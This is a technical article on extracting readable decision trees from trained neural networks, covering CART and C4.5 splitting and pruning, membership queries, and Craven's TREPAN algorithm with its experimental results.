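# Learning decision trees from trained neural networks by sampling and membership queries, with CART and C4.5

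## Decision-tree learners and the network as a source of labels

A decision tree is a classifier structured as a flow chart. Each internal node holds a test on the input, such as whether a patient's age is below 50. Each branch from the node is one outcome of the test, and each leaf holds a class. Classification starts at the top node, the root, and follows the branches that match the input's values to a leaf, whose class is the prediction. People can read a decision tree, at least when it is small.

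A neural network computes its prediction by passing the input values through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. On many problems it predicts better than a tree, but a reader can learn very little from its weights. Craven (1996) gives several reasons in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. Typical networks of that time already had hundreds or thousands of parameters, the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and a meaningful concept tends to be spread across many internal ("hidden") units.

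Tree extraction trains a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network, and aims to keep the network's predictions in a form people can read. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, call such a tree a global surrogate. In their notation, $b$ is the opaque model, $w$ is the readable one, and $S$ is a measure of error. Ordinary learning produces a directly learned tree by looking for one that makes $S(w(x), y)$ small, where $y$ is the true label of input $x$. Extraction replaces the true label with the network's prediction, so it produces an extracted tree by making $S(w(x), b(x))$ small. The learning algorithm can be the same in both cases.

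### How CART and C4.5 grow a tree

CART (Classification and Regression Trees) and C4.5 are the dominant algorithms for learning decision trees. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, working in statistics, published CART in 1984. Ross Quinlan, working in artificial intelligence, published C4.5 in 1993. Both algorithms start with all the training examples at the root, score many possible tests, choose the one that best separates the classes, and split the examples by its outcome. They repeat this on each group until it contains a single class or no test helps.

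*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) illustrates the procedure with ID3, the forerunner of C4.5, on a dataset of 14 Saturday mornings. Four features describe each morning (outlook, temperature, humidity, wind), and the label records whether it suited an unspecified activity. Outlook separates the classes best, so it becomes the root. Every overcast morning was suitable, so that branch ends in a leaf. The tree then classifies sunny mornings by humidity and rainy ones by wind, and it never uses temperature.

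A numerical feature also needs a threshold. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes how C4.5 finds the candidates. The algorithm sorts the values that occur at the node and takes the midpoint between each adjacent pair, so $N$ distinct values give $N-1$ candidates. CART treats numerical features in much the same way. For a discrete feature, C4.5 makes one branch for each value, while CART always divides the values into two sets. In their standard form, both algorithms use only one feature in each split.

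The search is greedy: the algorithm picks the best available test at each node and never revisits the choice. Quinlan conceded that ID3 could therefore overlook better trees. Suppose an input is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves two groups that are each half positive and half negative, so neither test appears useful. C4.5 stops there, although a tree with three internal nodes classifies every input correctly. More examples labelled by a network would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

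### A split worked by hand

CART usually scores a test by the decrease in Gini impurity. For a set $D$ of examples in which class $j$ has the share $p_j$,

$$\text{Gini}(D) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

This is the chance that two examples drawn at random from $D$, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is zero when the set is pure. C4.5 works with entropy, the average number of bits needed to state an example's class:

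$$\text{Info}(D) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

If test $T$ divides $D$ into groups $D_1, \ldots, D_k$, the information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{Gain}(D,T) = \text{Info}(D) - \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\text{Info}(D_i) .$$

The Gini decrease has the same form, with Gini impurity in place of entropy.

Suppose a test splits ten examples, six positive and four negative, sending five positives and one negative to the left and one positive and three negatives to the right. The Gini impurity before the split is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$. After the split, it is $1 - (5/6)^2 - (1/6)^2 = 0.278$ on the left and $1 - (1/4)^2 - (3/4)^2 = 0.375$ on the right, and the weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.278 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.317$. The entropies are calculated in the same way, using the entropy formula.

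| Measure | Before the split | Left group (5 positive, 1 negative) | Right group (1 positive, 3 negative) | Weighted average after | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity | 0.480 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.317 | 0.163 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.971 | 0.650 | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.256 |

Information gain has a known weakness: it favours tests with many outcomes. A patient's record number would put each of the ten examples in a group of its own and achieve the largest possible gain, 0.971 bits, while being useless for the next patient. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the split information, which is the entropy of the group sizes:

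$$\text{Split}(D,T) = -\sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\log_2\frac{|D_i|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{Gain ratio} = \frac{\text{Gain}(D,T)}{\text{Split}(D,T)} .$$

Groups of six and four give a split information of 0.971, which equals the original entropy only because the classes also number six and four. The gain ratio is 0.256/0.971, or 0.264. C4.5 selects the test with the highest gain ratio among those whose gain is at least average.

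With so few examples, even the gain ratio can mislead. The record number has a split information of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ and a gain ratio of 0.292, which is higher than the sensible test's. C4.5 still rejects the record number because it requires at least two outcomes of a test to each receive a minimum number of examples. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the record number's gain ratio falls below 0.1, so the sensible test scores higher even without this rule.

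Thresholds raise a similar difficulty, because a numerical feature with many distinct values offers many possible thresholds, and one of them may have a high gain by chance. In Release 8 of C4.5, Quinlan subtracted a penalty of $\log_2(N-1)/|D|$ bits from the gain of any threshold test, roughly the number of bits per example needed to specify the threshold. On 20 data sets, the release, which also changed how C4.5 picks the threshold, lowered the error rate by 4% and tree size by 12% on average. For the split above, with ten distinct values among ten examples, the penalty is 0.317 bits, which exceeds the gain, so Release 8 would reject the split. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 distinct values, the penalty is 0.010 bits, well below the gain of the same split.

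### Pruning

A tree grown until its leaves are pure usually fits chance patterns in the training data. CART and C4.5 therefore grow a large tree and then prune it, but they use different evidence to decide what to prune.

CART's method is cost-complexity pruning. It puts a price $\alpha$ on every leaf and looks for the subtree $T$ that minimises

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T| ,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training examples that the subtree misclassifies and $|T|$ is its number of leaves. At a price of zero the full tree wins. As the price rises, branches drop out one after another, beginning with the branch that reduces error least per leaf. The outcome is a nested series of trees that ends with the bare root, and CART picks the member that does best on examples it did not use for growing, either a held-out set or the held-out parts of a cross-validation. If the ten examples above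 were the whole training set, the split would lower the number of errors from four to two, a reduction of 0.2 for one extra leaf. It would survive as long as $\alpha$ stayed below 0.2.

C4.5's error-based pruning needs no held-out examples. As Craven explains, it considers replacing each internal node with a leaf or with one of the node's own branches, and judges the change by a confidence interval around the error rate on the training examples. Quinlan's 1993 book uses the upper end of that interval as a deliberately pessimistic estimate, by default at a confidence level of 25%. In the worked split, this upper limit is about 39% for the leaf with one error in six examples, 54% for the leaf with one error in four, and 56% for the undivided node with four errors in ten. The two leaves therefore have an estimated $6 \times 0.39 + 4 \times 0.54 = 4.5$ errors in total, against 5.6 for the undivided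 node, so C4.5 would keep the split. The rule penalizes small leaves because the true error rate could easily be much higher than the rate observed on only four examples.

### Why the examples run out

Each of these safeguards is a response to the way the algorithms divide the examples at every split, which leaves fewer for choosing the next test. In Quinlan's weather data, the root test is chosen using 14 mornings, and the humidity test just below it using five. Real data sets are larger, but the same shortage appears deeper in the tree. One of Craven's test problems uses data on 303 heart patients from Cleveland, with about 273 available for training at a time. If every split divided its patients evenly, a node five levels below the root would receive eight or nine. Real splits are uneven, so some nodes would receive even fewer.

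With so few examples at a node, an irrelevant feature can separate the classes by chance. If the node has two positive and two negative examples, a yes/no feature with values set by coin tosses separates them perfectly with probability 1/8. With 20 such features, the probability that at least one does so is about 93%, and the algorithm will put that feature in the tree. With 40 examples at the node, this is almost impossible. Quinlan saw the effect in practice. After he added ten random numerical features and ten random discrete ones to each of his 20 data sets, the error rate of the older C4.5 rose by an average of 12%.

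In a survey of models that combine trees with networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) say that trees usually generalise less well than networks because of this thinning of data. That is probably only part of the reason, since the survey also lists the rigidity of single-feature tests as a weakness of trees, which extra examples don't fix.

### The network as oracle

Ordinarily, the only remedy is to collect more labelled examples, which may require more patients and diagnoses. A trained network offers another, because it can classify any complete input in one forward pass, a single run of the computation from input to output. A network used this way is called an oracle. If only eight training patients reach a node, a program can generate another thousand inputs that meet the node's path constraints (all the conditions on the path from the root), have the network label them, and choose the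 next test using all 1,008 examples. TREPAN, which Craven developed between 1994 and 1996, works this way and makes new queries to choose each split.

Learning theory calls such a question a membership query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers a learner that has to identify an unknown set $L^*$ within a universe $U$ of possible inputs. The learner submits one element $x$ of $U$ and receives "yes" if $x$ belongs to $L^*$ and "no" otherwise. In her poker example, the universe is all pairs of hands, and the unknown set contains those pairs in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner submits a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the reply is "no". For a network with several classes, the reply is the predicted class instead of "yes" or "no".

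Angluin contrasts this with learning from random examples, where the learner calls a sampling oracle, EX( ), that takes no input. The oracle draws an element from a fixed probability distribution and returns it with its label, so the learner cannot choose which examples it gets. Ordinary training data consists of random examples like these.

Choosing which inputs the network labels can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that all inputs but age are fixed, and that the network's prediction changes once, at some unknown age between 0 and 100. Ten membership queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate the change to within a tenth of a year. With ages drawn at random, it would take roughly 2,000 labelled examples to leave an interval that narrow on average. CART and C4.5 do not search by halving, but they still benefit from queries because the learner can query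 inputs that reach a node short of data. If one random input in 32 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 examples there by random sampling takes about 32,000 draws. However, Angluin proved that for some families of sets no strategy of membership queries does much better than exhaustive search.

A membership query also has to be a complete input, and Angluin pointed out that this can be awkward. A learner testing one feature of a tumour would have to produce an entire simulated X-ray. A program can easily fill in a table of a dozen medical measurements, but the numbers may describe a patient who could not exist, and the network will still return a class.

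In ordinary data, two patients with identical measurements may have different diagnoses, and Quinlan noted that no tree can then classify both correctly. By contrast, a standard network is a fixed function, so it always gives identical inputs the same label. Because the tree is meant to reproduce the network, these labels contain no errors for that purpose. Pruning therefore no longer has to compensate for labelling errors, and serves mainly to keep the tree small and to remove tests that reflect chance patterns in a limited sample. The tree still learns the network's own mistakes along with everything else.

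### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted tree needs two scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which its prediction matches the true label, and fidelity is the share on which it matches the network's prediction.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a network decides on 100 loan applications and is right about 60 of them, and a tree extracted from it agrees with the network on 95. Each application has only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two models is right on each of the other five. If the network is right on three of these and the tree on two, the tree is right on $60 - 3 + 2 = 59$ applications overall. Its fidelity is 95% and its accuracy is 59%. The tree is an excellent account of how the network decides, but its lending decisions are barely better than coin flips.

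Craven extracted decision trees from neural networks that diagnosed faults in local telephone lines, a problem with three classes. The networks voted in groups of 20, and the trees agreed with the groups' votes on 89.3% of test cases. The trees were only 63.3% accurate, mainly because the networks were only 65.3% accurate.

There is a simple limit on how far the scores can drift. Wherever tree and network agree, they are right together or wrong together, so their accuracies can differ only through the inputs on which they disagree:

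$$|\text{accuracy of tree} - \text{accuracy of network}| \le 1 - \text{fidelity} .$$

The accuracy of a tree with 95% fidelity is thus within five percentage points of the network's. Conversely, a tree that was right on 90 of the loan applications, 30 more than the network, could have a fidelity of at most 70%. It might be the better model, but it would describe the network poorly.

All of these figures have to come from the same inputs. Craven measured fidelity on held-out examples from the original data, which emphasizes the cases that occur in practice. A tree may match the network almost perfectly on those examples and diverge from it on randomly generated inputs, or the reverse, so a fidelity figure is of little use unless the input distribution is stated.

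### Reading the weights or only querying

Li and colleagues use the customary names for three kinds of extraction method. Decompositional methods, which include many of the earlier ones, read the weights and describe the network's parts. Pedagogical methods, such as those based on membership queries, use only the network's inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two approaches. In a toy network of Craven's, one output unit receives five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. A decompositional method can deduce with certainty that the unit is on whenever the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, because the sum is then at least 10 whatever the other two are. A pedagogical method would submit inputs and record the outputs. Here 32 queries cover every case, but 30 yes/no inputs have over a billion combinations, and a tree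 learned from a sample of them is an estimate. Many decompositional methods, however, assume hidden units that act almost like on/off switches, and the number of candidate rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Pedagogical methods have no such requirements. The algorithms in Dancey's *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), for instance, need no special architecture or training procedure and also work on classifiers that are not networks. But a tree may not be able to express what a network has learned, and Li and colleagues doubt that an ordinary decision tree can do so for deep networks.

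## TREPAN, 1994 to 1996: choosing each split with fresh queries

Until 1994, most programs that explained trained networks searched for if-then rules. Such a program proposed a rule and kept it if the network gave the rule's class to every input that met its conditions. Craven and Shavlik show in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that $n$ yes/no features allow $3^n$ rules, because each feature can appear in a rule as true, appear as false, or be left out. Fifteen features give 14 million rules, and 57 features, as in one of the DNA problems below, give more than $10^{27}$. Some programs therefore capped the number of conditions per rule, but a network whose predictions depend on many features at once may have no valid short rules.

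Craven and Jude Shavlik, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, treated extraction as a learning problem in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994). The network labels examples, and a learning algorithm generalises from them as it would from any other data. Their algorithm learned conjunctive rules, which require all their conditions to hold, and m-of-n rules, which require at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions. In their experiments, it was more efficient than conventional search.

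The 1994 algorithm still used what Angluin calls subset queries, which test whether every input in a region belongs to a given class. These are hard to answer for a network with hidden layers, and the methods available at the time might confirm only rules that were narrower than necessary. Craven therefore switched to membership queries, which take less computation and which almost any classifier can answer. He also replaced rules with trees, because a tree assigns a class to every input from its first node onwards, whereas a growing set of rules leaves parts of the input space uncovered, and these parts become harder to find as the rules accumulate. Craven and Shavlik presented the resulting algorithm, TREPAN, at a conference in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's 1996 thesis describes a revised version and many more experiments.

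### The algorithm step by step

TREPAN takes a trained network, its training data and a few settings, most importantly the minimum number of instances per node and the maximum tree size. In the thesis, it proceeds as follows.

1. Query the network for the class of every training example, and use these answers in place of the true labels.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf. If it holds fewer training examples than the minimum, generate query instances to make up the difference, and have the network label them.
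3. Take the leaf with the highest priority, and choose a test for it using its training examples and its query instances together.
4. Create a new leaf for each outcome of the test. Pass the training examples down to the leaves they reach, and record the path constraints of each leaf.
5. Top up each new leaf to the minimum with new query instances that meet its path constraints, and give the leaf the most common class among its instances.
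6. Close the leaf if all its instances have the same class and there are enough of them. Otherwise, put it in the queue.
7. Return to step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its maximum size, then merge any branches whose leaves all predict the same class.

A node's query instances do not pass down to its children, so every node gets a fresh draw.

All of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes, so a tree with 15 internal nodes has 16 leaves. With 1,000 instances for each of these 31 nodes, growing the tree takes at most 31,000 queries, plus one for each training example. At most 15,000 of the 31,000 help to choose tests, and the rest determine the classes of the leaves. The thesis experiments used 10,000 instances per node and up to 31 internal nodes, which raises the limit to 630,000 queries.

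### Generating inputs that reach a node

TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature from the training data and draws the feature's values from that estimate. Sampling uniformly from the region that a node's path constraints define would suit a tree meant to match the network equally well everywhere. But Craven expected that on many problems no small tree could do that, and he wanted the tree to be most faithful where real inputs are common.

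For a discrete feature, the estimate is the frequency of each value. If two thirds of the training patients are men, about two thirds of the generated patients will be too. For a continuous feature, TREPAN places a small bell curve (a Gaussian kernel) on each of the $m$ observed values $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m$ and averages them:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\;e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

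To draw from this distribution, TREPAN picks one of the observed values at random and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. When the path constraints limit the feature to a range, TREPAN keeps the value within it. With 273 training patients, $\sigma$ is 0.06, or about six years if ages from 0 to 100 have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With only nine patients, $\sigma$ is 0.33, or 33 years, and the estimate retains little of the data's shape. The formula for $\sigma$ does not depend on the feature's units, so if ages were left in years, a $\sigma$ of 0.06 would be about three weeks, and TREPAN would in effect copy the ages it had seen.

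Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it loses the correlations between them. Suppose two yes/no features always agree in real data, and each is true half the time. Drawn independently, they disagree in half of the query instances, so half of the network's answers are for inputs that never occur. Craven partly corrects this by estimating the distributions again lower in the tree. If the root splits on one of the two features, the other is always true among the training examples on one side and always false on the other. Estimating the distributions separately on each side then removes the impossible combinations.

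Fresh estimates also rest on fewer examples, so TREPAN uses statistical tests to decide whether a node needs its own. It compares the node's training examples with those behind the current estimates, which come from the nearest ancestor that has its own. For discrete features, it compares the counts of each value with a chi-squared test. For continuous features, it uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If any feature that the path leaves unconstrained differs significantly, the node gets new estimates. With many features, one will often differ by chance, so TREPAN divides the significance level, 0.10 in the thesis, by the number of features tested. With 13 features, the significance level for each test is 0.0077.

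An m-of-n test on the path makes it harder to draw inputs, because an input can pass the test in several ways. Craven works through an example with a continuous feature $x_1$, uniform between 0 and 1, and a yes/no feature $x_2$ that is true half the time. To reach the node, an input must have $x_1 > 0.4$ and satisfy at least one of two conditions, $x_1 < 0.6$ and $x_2 = \text{true}$. Given that $x_1$ exceeds 0.4, it is below 0.6 with probability 1/3, while $x_2$ is true with probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one condition to enforce with chances proportional to these probabilities, which are 2/5 for $x_1 < 0.6$ and 3/5 for $x_2 = \text{true}$. It then draws both features subject to that condition. For a test that requires $m$ conditions, it repeats the choice until $m$ of them hold. To generate an input that fails the test, it makes $n-m+1$ of the conditions false.

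The generated inputs do not exactly follow the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although Craven says they do. In his example, TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy both conditions $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 40\%$ of the time, but their share among all inputs that reach the node is $\frac{1}{6} \div \frac{2}{3} = 25\%$. TREPAN therefore generates too many inputs that satisfy more conditions than the test requires. Drawing both features freely and discarding any input that failed the test would give the correct share, and in this example it would discard only a third of the draws.

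Several m-of-n tests on the same path could also require conflicting values of a feature, and no efficient general method is known for finding values that satisfy all the tests. TREPAN avoids this problem by never using a feature in more than one m-of-n test on any path.

### Searching for an m-of-n split

An m-of-n split can say in one node what would take many single-feature splits. Take the test "at least two of $a$, not-$b$ and $c$". A tree with single-feature splits has to check $a$ first and then follow up each answer separately, which takes five internal nodes. If the conditions concern $n$ different yes/no features, the number of internal nodes is

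$$\binom{n+1}{m} - 1 ,$$

so a test for four out of ten conditions would take 329.

This compactness comes with a very large number of possible tests, which TREPAN searches greedily. It first finds the best single-feature test, much as C4.5 does. Craven describes the candidate thresholds as coming from the training examples at the node, so the query instances help to rank thresholds but do not add new ones. TREPAN considers the midpoint between two adjacent examples only if the network assigned them different classes, because information gain is never highest anywhere else.

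TREPAN builds an m-of-n test starting from the best single-feature test. At each step, it tries adding one more condition and either keeps $m$ the same or raises it by one. From "2 of $\{a, b\}$" it can reach "2 of $\{a, b, c\}$", which is easier to pass, or "3 of $\{a, b, c\}$", which is harder. It can also lower $m$ indirectly by adding both a condition and its opposite. One of $c$ and not-$c$ always holds, so "2 of $\{a, b, c, \text{not-}c\}$" means the same as "1 of $\{a, b\}$", and TREPAN simplifies it to that.

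The 1995 paper and the thesis run this search differently. In the paper, TREPAN scores tests by gain ratio and climbs from a single current best test. In the thesis, it scores them by information gain, since the gain ratio's correction for tests with many outcomes is of little use when every test has two. It also keeps the two best tests at each step (a beam search of width two). Craven gives an example where keeping two helps. Suppose the right test is "at least two of not-$x_1$, not-$x_2$ and not-$x_3$". As single-feature splits, $x_1$ and not-$x_1$ are the same test with its branches swapped, so they have the same gain. A search that starts from $x_1$ alone never finds the right test, but a beam of two can keep both $x_1$ and not-$x_1$.

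With thousands of instances, almost any extra condition raises the gain slightly. In the thesis version, TREPAN accepts a condition only if it significantly changes how the instances are divided, according to a chi-squared test at the 0.05 level. It then goes through the conditions once and drops any whose removal doesn't lower the gain. This search takes the most computation of any part of the algorithm. Craven shows that the time to expand a node grows at most in proportion to $s^2 f^3 v^2$, where $s$ is the number of instances at the node, $f$ the number of features and $v$ the largest number of values a discrete feature can take. Without m-of-n splits, the bound is $d s^2 f$, where $d$ is the depth of the node.

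### Which leaf comes next, and when to stop

For CART and C4.5, the order in which nodes are expanded makes no difference to the full tree. It does for TREPAN, which usually stops because the tree has reached its maximum size. TREPAN grows the tree best-first, and the priority of a node $N$ is

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)) ,$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. Another with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first, although only a quarter as many inputs arrive there. The scores have a direct meaning: the tree and the network disagree on 4% of all inputs at one node and on 5% at the other.

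A node needs no further split once the network gives nearly everything in it the same class. To be confident of that from a sample, TREPAN uses a lower confidence limit on the share of the most common class. When all $n$ answers agree, the limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, where $z$ comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence level. Setting this equal to $1-\varepsilon$ gives the number of unanimous answers needed:

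$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} .$$

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik allowed up to 5% of inputs to belong to other classes, with a 5% chance of error. These settings give $z = 1.645$ and $n = 51.4$, so the formula requires 52 answers. The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number needed. If exactly 95% of inputs belong to the main class, the chance that all $n$ answers agree is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at 59 answers.

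In the thesis version, a node already holds its full sample when this rule applies, so it usually has the 52 answers the rule needs. But a single answer that differs from the rest, even among 10,000, keeps the node open. Most trees are therefore limited by the maximum size, which the user sets according to how large a tree people will want to read. TREPAN can also hold back part of the training data (10% in the thesis experiments), measure the tree's fidelity on it after every expansion, and return the tree that scored best.

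TREPAN merges branches that predict the same class, which leaves all predictions unchanged, but it does no pruning of the kind that CART and C4.5 rely on. The usual objection to stopping early is that a split of little use by itself may make a very good later split possible. Craven reported that TREPAN did not seem to have this problem in practice, and suggested that m-of-n splits may be less prone to it than single-feature splits.

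### The 1995 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) in 468 sequences, telling protein-coding DNA from other DNA in 20,000 sequences, and predicting the party of 435 members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. They made the last problem harder by removing the most informative vote. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik also learned trees directly from the training data with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a 1991 algorithm by Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani that uses m-of-n splits. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 instances per split and stopped at 15 internal nodes. In the table below, an m-of-n split counts as $n$ symbols, one for each condition.

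| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes (C4.5 / ID2-of-3 / TREPAN) | Symbols (C4.5 / ID2-of-3 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 15.7 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 48.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 12.6 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 47.5 / 23.8 |
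| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 66.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 455.3 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 19.2 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 77.3 / 20.8 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly learned trees on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. The share of the network's advantage that they kept varied widely. Dividing the extracted tree's lead over C4.5 by the network's lead over C4.5 gives $10.8/13.5$, or 80%, for heart disease, 53% for voting, 52% for promoters, and $1.1/3.8$, or 29%, for protein coding. The promoter trees matched the true labels more often than they matched the networks, so the trees were sometimes right where the networks were wrong.

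The comparison with C4.5 cannot show whether the queries explain TREPAN's results, because TREPAN also used m-of-n splits and had a cap of 15 internal nodes, and C4.5 did not. Compared with ID2-of-3, which also uses m-of-n splits, TREPAN closes 73% of the gap for heart disease, 58% for promoters, 16% for protein coding and 68% for voting. But ID2-of-3 still learned from the true labels, without queries or the cap. Craven and Shavlik did not run C4.5 on the relabelled training data, limit it to 15 nodes, or give TREPAN single-feature splits, the combination later used in ExTree. The problems were also not a random selection, since Craven explains in his thesis that he chose them because networks did better on them than directly learned trees.

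### Six problems, with larger samples

For the thesis, Craven repeated the four experiments with the revised algorithm, using 10,000 instances per node and a maximum of 31 internal nodes. He also improved ID2-of-3, mainly by adding C4.5's pruning and the safeguards from TREPAN's search for splits, and called the result ID2-of-3+. He added two new problems. In NETtalk, the task is to predict the stress on a letter in an English word, given the letters around it, and there are five classes. In the other, groups of 20 networks diagnose telephone faults, and each group has nearly 11,000 weights and other parameters. TREPAN needs no adjustment for a group, because each query returns a single class however many networks vote on it.

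| Data set | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | TREPAN | TREPAN fidelity | Share of gap to C4.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 73% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 87% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 48% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 43% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 57% |
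| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 64% |

TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both direct learners on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. Its lead on promoters and voting could be due to chance. ID2-of-3+ beat TREPAN on NETtalk, which Craven attributes largely to the size cap. The ID2-of-3+ trees averaged 137 internal nodes, compared with 26 for TREPAN's. Small differences in the table deserve some caution. C4.5's accuracy on the heart data rose from 71.0% in the paper to 74.6% in the thesis, a larger change than TREPAN's lead over C4.5 on five of the six problems.

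The most striking change from 1995 is the improvement on protein coding, from 29% of the gap to 73%. The trees averaged 9.0 internal nodes, down from 10.0, but their splits became much longer, and the average number of feature references (the thesis's name for symbols) nearly doubled from 36.0 to 70.5. Several settings changed at once, so the source of the improvement is uncertain.

The tree that Craven prints for protein coding gives an example of m-of-n splits. It has only two internal nodes, and its features record whether particular codons (three-letter DNA words) are present in a sequence. One node tests whether at least 14 of 28 listed codons are present or absent as specified. A tree with single-feature splits would need over 77 million internal nodes to express the same test. The m-of-n version fits on a few lines, but most readers would have to count matches to apply it to a particular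 sequence.

Craven measured readability by counting internal nodes and feature references, and concluded that TREPAN's trees were generally as comprehensible as conventional ones. The node counts support this conclusion, but the reference counts support it only for some problems. They strongly contradict it for promoters, where TREPAN's trees averaged 105.5 references and C4.5's averaged 7.0. TREPAN's trees were 2.4 points more accurate on that problem, but the difference was not statistically significant. Craven thought one reason for the many references was that the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence. TREPAN Reloaded, a much later variant, tries to make the trees easier to understand by changing how the algorithm selects features.

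### Taking TREPAN apart

To find out which parts of TREPAN were useful, Craven removed or replaced them one at a time and measured fidelity on the test data as each tree grew to 31 internal nodes. These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of queries, because everything else stayed the same.

Without query instances, TREPAN learned only from the training examples, still labelled by the network. Fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, promoters and NETtalk. On heart disease and promoters, it often fell as the trees grew, the usual sign of overfitting to too few examples. Queries made little difference on protein coding and voting. Craven attributes the protein-coding result to the large training sets, about 15,000 sequences each. Voting had fewer than 400 training examples, so that explanation cannot apply there, and queries do not always help when data are scarce.

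On the telephone-fault problem, queries lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Many features of a telephone line depend on each other, but TREPAN's generator draws each feature separately, so it produced misleading combinations of readings. The network still classified these combinations, and the tree used its limited number of nodes to reproduce those classifications. Craven suggested replacing the generator with a model that represents known dependencies, such as a Bayesian network, but he did not test one.

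Other experiments changed how TREPAN generates its instances. Drawing every feature uniformly from its range, instead of from the estimated distributions, lowered fidelity considerably on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults, with the largest fall on telephone faults. Estimating the distributions only once, at the root, made almost no difference on any problem. A rough estimate of where the data lie was therefore useful, but re-estimating the distributions lower in the tree, using statistical tests, had no measurable benefit on these problems, and the telephone-fault trees remained poor despite it. Re-estimation was meant to capture dependencies between features, but it captured too few of them.

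Craven also replaced the m-of-n splits with single-feature splits. With the same number of internal nodes, the single-feature trees had lower fidelity on most problems. The gap was largest on promoters, where a single m-of-n node agreed with the network more often than much larger single-feature trees did. This comparison favours m-of-n splits because it counts a test with 17 conditions as one node. Craven did not make the fairer comparison between trees with equal numbers of feature references.

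Best-first growth mattered least. When Craven had TREPAN add a whole level at a time, fidelity at a given size was nearly the same on every problem. The practical benefit of best-first growth is finer control over tree size, since a user can ask for exactly nine internal nodes instead of having to choose between seven and fifteen.

### Networks that predict numbers or choose actions

Craven trained or assembled the networks for the six classification problems himself. He also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built without intending to extract anything from them.

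Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. It had 69 input features, such as interest rates, stock indices and currency futures, but used only 20 of them by the end of training. Its main output was the size of the next day's change. A decision tree with a class at each leaf cannot reproduce that, so Craven had TREPAN learn only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. The test set was the last 216 trading days of the data, which ended in January 1994.

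| Method | Accuracy | Internal nodes | Feature references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% | – | – |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 5 | 14 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% | 78 | 303 |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 103 | 103 |
| Predict the same direction as the day before | 52.8% | – | – |

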